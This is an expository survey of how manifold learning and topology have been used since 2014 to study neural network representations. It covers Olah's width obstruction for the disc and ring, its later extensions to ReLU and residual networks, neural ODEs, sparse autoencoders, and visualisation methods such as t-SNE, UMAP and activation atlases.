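# Manifold learning and topology as tools for understanding neural networks, 2014 to 2026

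## What do manifold, topology and representation mean here?

Manifold learning is a family of statistical methods for recovering a curved, low-dimensional shape from points scattered on it. Topology is the branch of mathematics that studies the properties of a shape that stretching and bending don't change. Since about 2014, researchers have applied both to artificial neural networks, hoping to explain how a network gets from its input to its answer. They treat the numbers inside a network as the coordinates of a point in a space. The points that real inputs produce form shapes, which researchers can describe, measure and sometimes alter.

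### From an input to a point in space

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights *W*, adds a list of constants *b*, and applies a simple function σ to every entry:

a⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(W⁽ˡ⁾ a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾)

A common choice of σ is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) counts the input as layer 0, and the network computes each later list from the one before it. A layer's list is called its activations, or its representation of the input. A photograph enters the network as pixel brightnesses, and text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A language model computes one list per token at every layer.

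Two numbers locate a point on a page, and three locate a point in a room. A longer list locates a point in a space with one axis for each number. Distance is calculated the same way in all of these spaces, by taking the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two points' coordinates. Mistral 7B, a small open language model, represents each token with 4,096 numbers (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, 2025), so each token is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A single axis often has no clear meaning of its own, so researchers look instead at where the points lie relative to one another.

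### A circle in a hundred dimensions

Take a space with 100 axes and pick two perpendicular directions in it, *u* and *v*, each of length one. For every angle θ, mark the point

p(θ) = cos θ · u + sin θ · v

The marked points form a circle of radius one. Each point is a list of 100 numbers, all of which may be nonzero if *u* and *v* run obliquely to the axes, but a single number, θ, is enough to locate it. The circle therefore has intrinsic dimension 1 and ambient (surrounding) dimension 100. The smallest flat space that contains it is a plane, which has dimension 2. If the circle is bent up and down like the rim of a potato crisp, the smallest flat space that contains it has dimension 3, but its intrinsic dimension is still 1.

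A manifold is a set that looks like flat space of some fixed dimension near each of its points. The survey *Manifold learning* (Meila and Zhang, 2023) makes this precise with charts. A chart is a smooth map, with a smooth inverse, from a neighbourhood on the manifold to a patch of ordinary *d*-dimensional space. Where two charts overlap, the change from one to the other must also be smooth. A circle is a manifold with *d* = 1, because any short arc of it can be straightened into a piece of a line. It needs two charts because any single coordinate for the whole loop has to jump somewhere, as the angle θ does from 360 degrees back to 0. A figure eight is not a manifold, because four branches meet at its crossing and no neighbourhood of that point can be straightened into a piece of a line.

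The tangent space at a point is the flat space that best matches the manifold there. For the circle, it is the line in the direction −sin θ · u + cos θ · v. The 99 directions perpendicular to that line make up what *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) calls the normal space, and a step along any of them leaves the circle. A step in a random direction usually leaves it too, because on average only one hundredth of the step's squared length lies along the tangent.

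Distance can also be measured in two ways, in a straight line or along the manifold. Opposite points on the unit circle are 2 apart in a straight line but π, about 3.14, apart along the curve. For points ten degrees apart, the two distances differ by only about a tenth of a percent. The length of the shortest path that stays on the manifold is called the geodesic distance. Meila and Zhang motivate it with ethanol, a molecule of nine atoms whose positions take 27 coordinates to describe. Two groups of atoms rotate against the middle of the molecule, so its arrangements lie close to a two-dimensional torus (the surface of a doughnut). The straight line between two such arrangements passes mostly through physically impossible ones, so the molecule has to move along the surface to get from one to the other.

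### Topology and geometry

A homeomorphism is a continuous one-to-one map with a continuous inverse. It can stretch and bend a shape but cannot tear it or merge two of its points. The circle in 100 dimensions is homeomorphic to an ellipse, to the rim of the crisp, and to a crooked loop that runs through all 100 dimensions. It is not homeomorphic to a line segment or a figure eight, because making the first would require cutting the circle and making the second would require gluing two of its points together.

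Whether two shapes are homeomorphic doesn't depend on how each sits in the space around it. Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2022), in *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data*, point out that a knotted ring is homeomorphic to a plain one, although deforming one into the other in three dimensions would require cutting it. This matters a good deal for a classifier, because whether a flat plane can separate two classes depends on how they sit in the space.

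Betti numbers partly describe a shape's topology. β₀ counts its separate pieces, β₁ its loops, and β₂ its enclosed cavities. A circle has Betti numbers (1, 1, 0). *Topology of deep neural networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) lists (1, 0, 1) for a sphere and (1, 2, 1) for a torus, whose two loops go around the hole and around the tube. Homeomorphic shapes have the same Betti numbers, but so do some shapes that are not homeomorphic. A solid doughnut has (1, 1, 0), like the circle, and a branching tree has the same Betti numbers as a single point. When researchers have only sample points from a shape, they estimate its Betti numbers with persistent homology, which records the range of distance scales over which each piece, loop or cavity persists.

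Geometry covers lengths, angles and curvature, which topology leaves out. A map that preserves distances along a manifold is called an isometry, and this is a much stricter condition than being a homeomorphism. If the twelve months are evenly spaced in order around a loop, squeezing June, July and August into a hundredth of its length leaves the topology unchanged. But it changes the distances between months, and so changes how similar two months appear when similarity is measured by distance along the loop.

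### The manifold hypothesis

A greyscale photograph of 384 by 288 pixels is a point in a space of 110,592 dimensions. Nearly all points in that space look like static, and photographs of real things occupy very little of it. We can expect the part they occupy to have a shape, because sliding an object across the scene, enlarging it or dimming the lamp changes the picture gradually, so its point traces a continuous curve. Christopher Olah gave this argument in a footnote to the essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014). The manifold hypothesis is the general claim that natural data in a high-dimensional space lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension.

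*Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy, 2025) gives the example of 72 photographs of a car, taken every five degrees around a full turn. The paper applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a dataset varies most. Plotted on the first three of these directions, the photographs form an irregular loop, with the camera positions in order and roughly evenly spaced. Only the camera angle varies, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. Even so, the first 20 directions together account for just 91.5% of the variance, because the loop bends through many dimensions.

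The manifold hypothesis can hold for pictures of a car and fail for other data. Meila and Zhang cite statistical tests for it but consider them of little practical use, because the analyst must already know properties such as the manifold's dimension and volume.

Manifold learning assumes the manifold hypothesis. It takes a set of points in *D* dimensions and produces a shorter list of *m* coordinates for each point. Given a thousand points from the circle, each a row of 100 numbers, a good algorithm returns a thousand rows of two numbers that again lie around a loop. As the number of points grows, the result should approach a smooth map with a smooth inverse. The coordinates are unlabeled, so an analyst still has to work out that one of them is, say, the camera angle. They are also not unique, and outputs from two algorithms or two samples may not be comparable number by number. The algorithm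 also does not test whether the hypothesis holds. As Robinson and colleagues observe, it will fit some smooth structure even to points that did not come from a manifold.

### Three shapes that share a name

The word "manifold" refers to at least three different things in work on neural networks.

The data manifold is the low-dimensional set on which natural inputs are assumed to lie, such as the loop of car photographs. It does not depend on any network.

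The activation manifold belongs to one layer of one network. Mackey and colleagues define it as the part of activation space where activations occur in practice. *The Tangled Web They Weave* defines a similar but broader set, which combines the hidden layers and includes the activations for every conceivable input, even static.

A feature manifold is the curve or surface traced in activation space as a single concept changes value. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) treats a concept as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the years 1900 to 1999 on a line or the dates of the year on a cycle. If the values map continuously and one-to-one to directions in activation space, then for closed and bounded sets of values the resulting shape must be homeomorphic to the set. This conclusion depends mainly on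 the assumption about the mapping, and the evidence for that assumption so far comes from examples. One is a curve of years in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, along which the order of the points matches the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99.

Terminology is not settled. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, use "activation manifold" for the loop that the seven weekdays trace in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. That loop is a feature manifold as defined above. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, concede that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

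A fact about one of the three need not hold for the others. Naitzat and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to pick out five separate discs in a square. In the data, the class "disc" has five pieces. By the last layers the measured count was one. ReLU makes such a merger possible, because it sends many different inputs to the same point. (The timing is less certain. *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025) reproduces the rapid early fall in Betti numbers on similar toy data, but concludes that the true topology changes much more gradually than the measured numbers suggest.)

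Feature manifolds and activation manifolds can differ even without any merging. For example, a layer might encode the weekday on the circle p(θ) and the month on a second circle in a perpendicular plane, then add the two. Each feature manifold is a loop with intrinsic dimension 1, but the activations fill a torus, which has intrinsic dimension 2, an extra loop and a cavity. If some texts mention a weekday but no month, their activations lie on a circle instead. The full set of activations then has dimension 1 in some places and 2 in others, so it is not a manifold.

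Robinson and colleagues found something of this sort in the token embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model starts with, of four open models. Their test counts how many tokens lie within a given radius of a chosen token. On a *d*-dimensional manifold, that count grows like the radius to the power *d*, so an abrupt change in the growth rate points to a kink, a change of dimension or very strong curvature. All four models, including GPT-2, failed this test at many tokens. A smooth curve of years in one of GPT-2's middle layers is no evidence that its embeddings as a whole are smooth.

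Text is a harder case because its inputs are discrete. The days of the week have seven names, with no gradual path of inputs from "Monday" to "Tuesday", so any loop they form in activation space does not copy a loop in the raw data, whereas a loop formed by photographs taken from all around a car might.

### Directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Much research on language models starts from a simpler picture than curves. The linear representation hypothesis is the view that a network encodes concepts as directions whose contributions add up:

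h = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₖcₖ

Here *h* is the activation, each *c* is the fixed direction of one concept, and each *a* measures how strongly that concept is present. Mackey and colleagues give the example of the word "Paris", which might be a sum of "France", "capital cities" and "art", with no contribution from "baseball". As a concept's strength changes, its contribution traces a ray from the origin. Bhalla and colleagues describe a more general model in which each term of the sum is a point on that concept's manifold. A fixed direction is the special case where the manifold is a ray. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), notes from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, Olah separates the claim that contributions add up from the claim that every concept is one-dimensional.

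Superposition is the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. A space of 100 dimensions has room for at most 100 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network stores 1,000 features in it, some of them must overlap. Overlap causes interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active. If three others are active at strength 1, and each overlaps by 0.1, the reading can be off by 0.3. The error stays small because features are sparse, meaning that any one text involves few of the possible concepts. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that if at most *k* of *m* features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to read all of them with linear probes. Because *m* enters only through its logarithm, the number of features can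 grow exponentially with the width of the layer. If the readout doesn't have to be linear, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for recovering such directions when nobody knows them in advance. It is a small separate network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the formulation of Bhalla and colleagues, an activation *x* gives coefficients z = ReLU(xW), the reconstruction is zD, where the rows of *D* are the dictionary directions, and training minimises

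‖x − zD‖² + λR(z)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries at once. Dictionaries can be very large, and Anthropic reported one with 13 million features. An SAE can reproduce a curve, but it splits the curve among several entries. For the circle, the four entries *u*, −*u*, *v* and −*v* are enough, with at most two active at any point, but nothing in the output shows that the four belong to one loop.

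Finding a direction or a loop in the activations does not establish that the network uses it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, stress that a feature that people can describe well in words may play no part in the computation. Researchers usually check this with a causal intervention. They run the model on an input, replace one layer's activation with a different one, let the remaining layers finish, and see whether the output changes as predicted. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, did this with circular features. They moved the activation around the circle, and the model's answers changed as expected.

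The choice of replacement affects what an intervention can show about a feature. The point halfway between two opposite points of the circle is its centre, which is at distance 1 from every point on the circle. If a layer produces only points on the circle, replacing an activation with the centre gives the later layers an activation that no real input would produce. An odd output may then reflect the unusual replacement more than the role of the feature.

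## What did Olah's 2014 essay prove, and which of its claims held up?

Christopher Olah posted *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* in April 2014 and called it a developing research project. He studied networks with only two or three units per layer (each unit computes one of the layer's output numbers), because everything such a network does can be drawn. In these drawings, each hidden layer moves the points of the plane, and a straight line then separates the classes, so the hidden layers have to rearrange the data until such a line exists. Olah's main result is that for some datasets a narrow network cannot do this, however many layers it has.

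### The disc and the ring

The first theorem concerns layers with as many outputs as inputs and the activation function tanh, a smooth increasing function that maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. If the weight matrix *W* is non-singular, meaning that it has an inverse, the layer is a homeomorphism onto its image, because each of its steps is continuous and has a continuous inverse. Multiplying by the inverse of *W* reverses multiplication by *W*, subtracting the constants *b* reverses adding them, and tanh has a continuous inverse on its range because it is continuous and strictly increasing. A chain of such layers is therefore also a homeomorphism onto its image, so it never tears the plane or merges two points.

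Olah applied this to a dataset with two classes in the plane. Class A is the disc of points less than 1/3 from the origin, and class B is the ring of points between 2/3 and 1 from it. He claimed that no network can classify this dataset unless some layer has at least three units.

Suppose every layer has two units and every weight matrix is non-singular. Then the image of the ring still surrounds the image of the disc. If a line separated the two images, a parallel line through a point of the disc's image would lie entirely on the disc's side. But this parallel line would have to cross the surrounding ring, so part of the ring would also be on the disc's side, which contradicts the separation.

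A singular weight matrix maps every line in some direction to a single point. Any such line through the disc also crosses the ring, so the layer sends points from both classes to the same place, and no later layer can separate them. In Olah's demonstration, a network with two hidden units got stuck at about 80% accuracy.

With a third dimension, a plane can separate the disc from the ring. If each point (x, y) is given the height x² + y², the disc lies below height 1/9 and the ring lies between 4/9 and 1, so the plane at height 1/4 separates them. Units in a standard layer don't compute squares, but three of them can also separate the two classes if each marks out one side of a triangle around the disc. In Olah's example, an equilateral triangle just fits in the gap between the disc and the ring, with sides 1/3 from the origin and corners 2/3 from it.

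The same thing happens in one dimension, where class A is the interval from −1/3 to 1/3 and class B lies on both sides of it. A network with only one unit per layer cannot separate the classes. With two units, one can switch on above −1/2 and the other above 1/2, and a point belongs to A when only the first is on.

### Does the claim survive ReLU?

Olah's theorem does not cover ReLU, which merges points and so is not a homeomorphism. This matters because ReLU is a common activation function, and *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* states the claim about the disc and ring for neural networks in general. Two later theorems fill this gap.

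*Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (Johnson, 2018) concerns networks with *n* inputs, at most *n* units in each hidden layer, and a single output. It proves that every connected piece of every level set (the set of inputs that receive the same output score) extends to infinity, however many layers the network has. The proof starts with networks whose layers are one-to-one and then passes to the limit. This covers ReLU because tilting its flat part very slightly makes it one-to-one. The piece of the level set that contains the disc's centre must therefore leave the disc and cross the ring, so some point of the ring gets the same score as the centre.

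Johnson also trained two small networks on a disc and ring in a browser demonstration. With six hidden layers of two units each, the boundary between the classes curled most of the way around the disc but left a gap. With one hidden layer of three units, the boundary formed a closed loop.

Hanin and Sellke (2017), in *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width*, had already found the exact minimum width for ReLU networks. To approximate every continuous function of *d* inputs with one output, to any accuracy at every point of a bounded region, a network needs hidden layers of width d + 1. They show that width *d* fails for the bowl-shaped function Σ(xⱼ − 1/2)², whose level sets are spheres. In their construction for width d + 1, *d* units carry the input unchanged from layer to layer, and the remaining unit holds a running answer, which each layer updates by taking a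 maximum or minimum with a linear function. The construction can be very deep, though, because for a function that changes at a bounded rate, the number of layers grows like (1/ε)^(d+1), where ε is the permitted error.

The problem is harder with several outputs, and it is still mostly open. Hanin and Sellke showed that width n + m is enough for *n* inputs and *m* outputs. Chu and Weinkove (2026), in *The minimal width of neural networks and immersions of real projective space*, proved that ReLU networks need this width when *n* is 2, 3, 4, 7 or 8 and *m* is at most *n*. They used ChatGPT to help discover the results. Topology explains the case of two inputs and two outputs, which Hwang had settled earlier. To approximate a function that wraps a circle twice around itself, a network of width 3 would need a closed loop on the surface of a cylinder that goes around twice without crossing itself.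 No such loop exists, so the network needs width 4.

### Linked rings

Olah thought it unlikely that the images of one class would completely surround those of another, and offered links as a more plausible obstacle, such as two tori threaded through each other like links in a chain. Olah claimed that separating them takes a fourth dimension, and supported this with a second theorem about layers with non-singular weights. Such a layer preserves the shape of each torus and is also the end point of an ambient isotopy, a continuous movement of the whole space in which no two points ever meet.

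The proof builds the movement in stages. Any matrix with a positive determinant can change continuously into any other without becoming singular on the way, so the space can move gradually from its starting position to its position after multiplication by *W*. (If the determinant is negative, swapping two units makes it positive, which is why the theorem requires more than one unit.) The space then slides by *b*, and finally each coordinate moves along

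(1 − t)x + tσ(x)

as *t* goes from 0 to 1. Two linked tori cannot come apart during such a movement. So if a network of this kind with three units per layer separates two tori, they were never linked.

This theorem also leaves out ReLU. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) extended the result to every continuous monotonic activation function, meaning one that never switches between rising and falling. The proof uses the linking number, which counts how many times one closed curve winds through another. It is ±1 for two simply linked rings and 0 for any two curves that a plane can separate. The proof also uses the same formula, (1 − t)x + tσ(x). If σ never decreases, two points that differ in some coordinate keep their order in that coordinate for every t < 1. The rings can therefore touch only at t = 1. If they do, the layer has merged a point of one class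 with a point of the other, making perfect classification impossible. Otherwise, the linking number is unchanged.

The theorem holds in higher dimensions too, for closed shapes of dimension *m* and *n* that are linked in a space of dimension m + n + 1. The disc and ring are a special case, since a point (dimension 0) and a circle around it (dimension 1) are linked in the plane.

### Folding

Olah wrote that a layer "never cuts, breaks, or folds" space. Many later networks do fold it, and they escape the theorems. A residual network adds each block's output to its input, so a block can compute

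x + 2 ReLU(−x) = |x|

which folds the negative half of an axis onto the positive half. Try this on Olah's disc and ring, folding both axes at once. Everything lands in the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are positive. In the folded disc x + y is at most √2/3, about 0.47, and in the folded ring it is at least 2/3. The line x + y = 0.57 separates them, and no layer has had more than two units.

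Olah's claim about the disc and ring is therefore too broad as stated. It is correct for plain chains of layers with monotonic activations, but Ren and Lim show that width does not prevent unlinking in residual networks, in networks with a simplified form of transformer attention, or in networks with activations such as GELU, which is standard in transformers and dips slightly before it rises.

Ren and Lim also tested this on 6,000 points from two thickened, linked rings, using networks with three units per layer and 30 random starts at each depth. No plain ReLU network exceeded 92.8% accuracy at any depth from 3 to 20 layers. The best GELU networks reached 100% at depths from 5 to 12. In a separate comparison, residual networks reached 100% at every depth from 3 to 8. Ren and Lim then measured the smallest distance between the rings at each layer of three trained networks. The distance started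 at 0.83. In the ReLU network, it had fallen to zero after two layers because the rings had run into each other. In the residual network, the rings separated in the first layer and ended 3.73 apart.

### The easy way out

Olah predicted that a narrow network that cannot solve the problem would pull the classes apart anyway, stretching the tangled part as thin as possible. Olah called this "the easy way out". It would produce very steep changes in the output over small regions, and it could reach high accuracy without untangling anything. Olah was unsure whether this matters. A tiny remaining tangle seems harmless if accuracy is the only goal, but Olah's intuition was that relying on this shortcut would turn out to be a dead end.

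*Achieve the Minimum Width of Neural Networks for Universal Approximation* (Cai, 2022) proved the first half of that thought for average error rather than worst-case error. Its networks use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant where ReLU would set them to zero. The width they need is the larger of the number of inputs and the number of outputs, or 2 if both are 1. A network with two units per layer can therefore classify Olah's disc and ring with as few mistakes as we like, but it cannot eliminate them.

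As the neck in Johnson's picture shows, a network can cut a channel through the ring and move the disc out through it. A channel 0.01 wide takes up about 0.2% of the ring's area. The network has to misclassify only the points inside the channel, so halving the channel's width halves the errors.

Ren and Lim describe the 92.8% above as a topological ceiling, but their theorem rules out only 100%. By Cai's theorem, networks with three leaky-ReLU units per layer can get arbitrarily close to 100%, so the gap exists at least partly because training doesn't find these networks. Ren and Lim's own results also suggest a training problem, since the average accuracy of the ReLU networks fell from 84.3% at 3 layers to 50.3% at 20, although a deeper network can represent everything that a shallower one can.

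A family of models resembling one of the essay's proposals also gives some support to Olah's suspicion that stretching tangled manifolds thin, instead of separating them, has a drawback.

### Vector fields and neural ODEs

By the end of the essay Olah was "disenchanted" with standard layers and proposed two replacements. One was a layer that learns a vector field, an arrow at every point of the space, and moves the data along the arrows. Olah suggested placing arrows v₀ and v₁ at fixed anchor points and blending them:

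F(x) = (v₀f₀(x) + v₁f₁(x)) / (1 + f₀(x) + f₁(x))

where f₀ and f₁ are bell-shaped functions. Olah reported no experiments with this layer.

Neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, put a similar idea into practice. Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019), in *Augmented Neural ODEs*, explain them as a limit of residual networks. A residual network updates its activations in steps, hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + fₜ(hₜ). If the steps become infinitely small, the update becomes a differential equation,

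dh/dt = f(h, t)

in which *f* is a trained network that supplies the arrows. The input is the starting point, and a numerical solver follows the arrows for a fixed time to produce the features.

Two paths that follow the same arrows can never cross, because from any shared point there is only one way forward and one way back. The movement is therefore a homeomorphism, and Olah's obstruction applies to it. Dupont and colleagues give the example that no neural ODE on a line can send −1 to 1 and 1 to −1, since the two paths would have to meet. When they trained one to do this, it sent every input to zero, the best compromise. A residual network can make the swap easily because it moves points in finite steps, which lets them jump past each other.

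Dupont and colleagues then trained neural ODEs on a disc inside a ring. In the plane, the models eventually fit the training data in the way Olah had predicted. Because the training set was a finite sample, the ring's points had gaps between them, and the flow squeezed the disc out through these gaps. But the number of evaluations the solver needed nearly doubled during training, and the models did poorly on new points.

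Augmented neural ODEs solve this problem by appending zeros to the input. A point (x, y) becomes (x, y, 0), so the flow can lift the disc out of the ring through the new dimension. These models learned the task faster, and the solver's workload hardly grew. *Embedding Capabilities of Neural ODEs* (2023) proves that one extra dimension is always enough for a single output. Continuous normalising flows, which generate data by transforming random noise, cannot use added dimensions because every step must be invertible, as *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) points out.

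On images, Dupont and colleagues compared neural ODEs with and without added dimensions, keeping the number of parameters equal:

| Test accuracy | Neural ODE | Augmented neural ODE |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | 53.7% | 60.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 81.0% | 83.5% |

These gains are consistent with a topological obstruction in the image data but don't establish one. Extra dimensions also allow simpler and smoother flows when nothing is linked or surrounded, and that alone could explain the gains.

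Neural ODEs also help to partly answer Olah's question of whether networks with three units per layer can separate every pair of rings that isn't really linked. Cai uses a lemma showing that leaky-ReLU networks of width *d* can approximate the flow of a standard neural ODE in *d* dimensions as closely as we like at every point. So whenever such a flow can separate two rings in three dimensions, a network of width 3 can too.

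### Nearest-neighbour layers

Olah also proposed dropping the requirement that a flat plane separate the classes. A *k*-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier gives an input the label of the training examples closest to it, so points of the same class only need to lie near each other. Olah trained small convolutional networks on MNIST to 1% test error, removed the final layer and ran k-NN on the activations. This reduced the error by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

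Next Olah trained networks for k-NN directly. Each example in a training batch received a label from the other examples, with closer ones counting for more. The result was worse, with 4 to 5% error at best. This is weak evidence against the idea because Olah had spent little time on tuning. Contrastive learning, which also trains on the distances between examples, later succeeded on a large scale.

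### Why wide networks seldom meet the obstruction

These impossibility results all concern narrow networks. Olah wrote in the essay that with wider networks, "all this would be quite easy."

Ren and Lim use Hanin and Sellke's theorem to show that a single spare dimension is enough. A ReLU network of width d + 1 can separate any classes in *d* dimensions that are closed, bounded and don't touch, however they are linked. It computes a score that is close to 1 on one class and close to 2 on the other, without untangling them. Many image networks gain spare dimensions in their first layer. Dupont and colleagues note that most residual networks begin by applying many filters to the image, which has the same effect as appending zeros to the input.

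The other reason is that low-dimensional shapes rarely block each other in a high-dimensional space. When a shape of dimension *m* slides away, it sweeps out a region of dimension *m* + 1, which in a space of dimension *d* will generally miss a shape of dimension *n* if *m* + 1 + *n* is less than *d*. Two loops can therefore block each other in three dimensions but not in four. CIFAR-10 images lie in a space of 3,072 dimensions, but if two classes of images each had intrinsic dimension 30, they could block each other only in a space of 61 dimensions or fewer. This agrees with the figure Olah cites of 2*n* + 2 dimensions being enough to untangle any *n*-dimensional manifold. To surround another class completely, a class of CIFAR-10 images would need an intrinsic dimension of at least 3,071.

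A network that can represent a solution won't necessarily learn it in training. Ren and Lim placed ten pairs of linked three-dimensional spheres in a seven-dimensional space and trained ReLU networks of different widths to separate them. At width 7, where the theorem rules out perfect separation, the average accuracy was 87.9%. At width 8, where a perfect network exists if depth is unlimited, the five-layer networks averaged 86.7%, so accuracy didn't jump at the threshold. It then rose gradually, to 95.4% at width 14 and 99.6% at width 35. The networks needed several times the theoretical minimum width to come close to perfect separation.

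It is much less clear whether links occur in real data. Ren and Lim reduced CIFAR-10 images to three dimensions with PCA and searched for linked loops between classes. They consistently found links in 27 of the 45 pairs. On one linked pair, deer and dogs, networks with non-monotonic activations were on average 1.2 percentage points more accurate than those with monotonic ones. On an unlinked pair, frogs and ships, the difference was 0.1 points. The difference on the linked pair disappeared when the networks had residual connections, as the theory predicts.

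But the projection could have created the links. Two classes that are unlinked in 3,072 dimensions can easily become linked when projected into three, by the dimension count above. Deer and dogs also look more alike than frogs and ships, which could make them both harder to classify and more likely to overlap after PCA. Ren and Lim call the evidence correlational and make no claim about links in the full pixel space. In a 2025 online discussion of *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), Olah reported making little progress with topology after a decade of trying.

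The obstruction could still matter where a wide network has a narrow part. Ren and Lim mention the compressed middle layer of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and the small projections inside attention heads. They prove that an autoencoder with monotonic activations and no residual connections cannot make two classes separable by a plane if the classes are linked within a flat subspace whose dimension equals the width of the narrowest layer. This holds whatever the size of the input.

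## What do two-dimensional maps of activations show?

Olah could draw the tiny networks in the 2014 essay directly. Practical networks have layers of hundreds or thousands of units, so researchers must reduce the activations to two dimensions before plotting them. Olah's post *Visualizing MNIST* (2014) compares several algorithms for doing this on images of handwritten digits, and a later post, *Visualizing Representations* (2015), applies them to activations. Each algorithm produces a scatter plot in which nearby points should be similar, but which other features of the plot are meaningful depends on the algorithm.

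### From distances to neighbours

The simplest map uses PCA to plot each activation along the two directions of greatest variance. This is a projection, so it can shorten distances but never lengthen them. A gap between two groups on the map is therefore a gap in the full space too. Groups that overlap on the map may still be far apart in a direction it leaves out.

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) moves points around the plane to make their distances match the original ones. It minimises

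C = Σ (d*ᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)²

where d*ᵢⱼ is the original distance between points *i* and *j*, and dᵢⱼ is their distance on the map. This works poorly when most of the original distances are similar, as they often are in many dimensions. *Visualizing MNIST* gives the example of two similar images of the digit 1, which are 4.53 apart in pixel space, while two very different images are only 12.0 apart. A plane has room for just three points at equal distances from one another, so MDS cannot reproduce thousands of nearly equal distances.

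Isomap applies MDS to geodesic distances, which are distances along the manifold. A standard test case is the Swiss roll, a set of points scattered on a sheet rolled into a spiral. Points on adjacent turns are close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet. Isomap first builds a graph by joining each point to its *k* nearest neighbours. It then finds the shortest path through the graph between every two points and uses its length as an estimate of the geodesic distance. Finally, it runs MDS on these estimates, which lays the sheet out flat and preserves distances along it. If noise or a large *k* joins two adjacent turns, even a single bad link can spoil the map, because many shortest paths will run through it.

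Two other methods keep only local relations. Locally linear embedding writes each point as a weighted sum of its neighbours, then looks for points in the plane that satisfy the same weights. Laplacian eigenmaps minimise

Σ wᵢⱼ ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²

where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between two neighbours and yᵢ is a point's position on the map. A constraint on the overall spread stops all the points from collapsing into one. Neither method tries to keep the distances between points that are far apart. When de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, mapped 23,800 mouse brain cells with Laplacian eigenmaps, the major classes shrank almost to single points, because no links joined them in the neighbour graph.

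### t-SNE and UMAP

The two most popular methods also work with neighbours. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) converts the distances from each point *i* into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²)

Here the distances are the original ones, and the sum runs over all points other than *i*. The algorithm chooses each width σᵢ so that every point has the same effective number of neighbours, a setting known as the perplexity. It averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and divides by the number of points to get pᵢⱼ. On the map, it defines a similar probability qᵢⱼ, proportional to 1/(1 + distance²). It then moves the points to reduce

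Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ)

The loss is high when close neighbours, which have a large pᵢⱼ, end up far apart on the map. For points that are not neighbours, pᵢⱼ is close to zero, so their exact distance on the map has little effect on the loss. t-SNE therefore preserves information about which points are near each other but discards most information about how far apart the groups are. It also discards density, because σᵢ is smaller where points are more crowded.

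UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) starts from a graph of *k* nearest neighbours and gives closer neighbours stronger links. It then repeatedly picks a link, pulls the two linked points together on the map, and pushes one of them away from a few random points. Contrastive learning trains networks with a similar pull and push. UMAP's pull is stronger than t-SNE's, so its clusters are tighter.

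Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, showed that UMAP's random sampling of points makes the repulsion between points much weaker than its published formula implies. For 1,000 points and default settings, their corrected formula gives a typical unlinked pair a repulsion weight of about 0.02 instead of 1. They conclude that UMAP mostly reproduces which points are linked and preserves little information about how strong the links are.

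### Maps of trained networks

*Visualizing Representations* begins with a small MNIST network that has 100 hidden units. The ten digits are tangled together on a map of the raw pixels but much more separate on a map of the hidden layer. Olah also mapped a network that translated English into French, using the activations at the end of each English sentence. To Olah's surprise, the sentences grouped mainly by their first word. One possible reason is that the network was about to produce the first French word, so its activations emphasised the information needed for that word.

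Another of Olah's maps shows each network as a single point. Olah listed the distances between each network's activations for a fixed set of inputs, then applied t-SNE to the lists. Rotating a representation or swapping two units doesn't change these distances, so networks that differ only in these ways appear in the same place on the map.

The best-known map of a large network is the activation atlas, which Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They ran a million photographs through the image classifier InceptionV1 and took the activation for one random patch of each. They used UMAP to place these activations on a plane, divided the plane into a grid, and averaged the activations in each cell. For each average, they generated an image that would produce roughly that activation. Across the atlas of a middle layer, the images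 change from animal heads to fur, then to legs, bare ground and beaches.

Some of what the atlas displays may exist only on the map. Carter and colleagues traced smooth paths across it, such as one from a single fruit to many, but warned that they didn't know how these paths run in the full activation space. The atlas also averages activations, and the result may be one that no real input produces.

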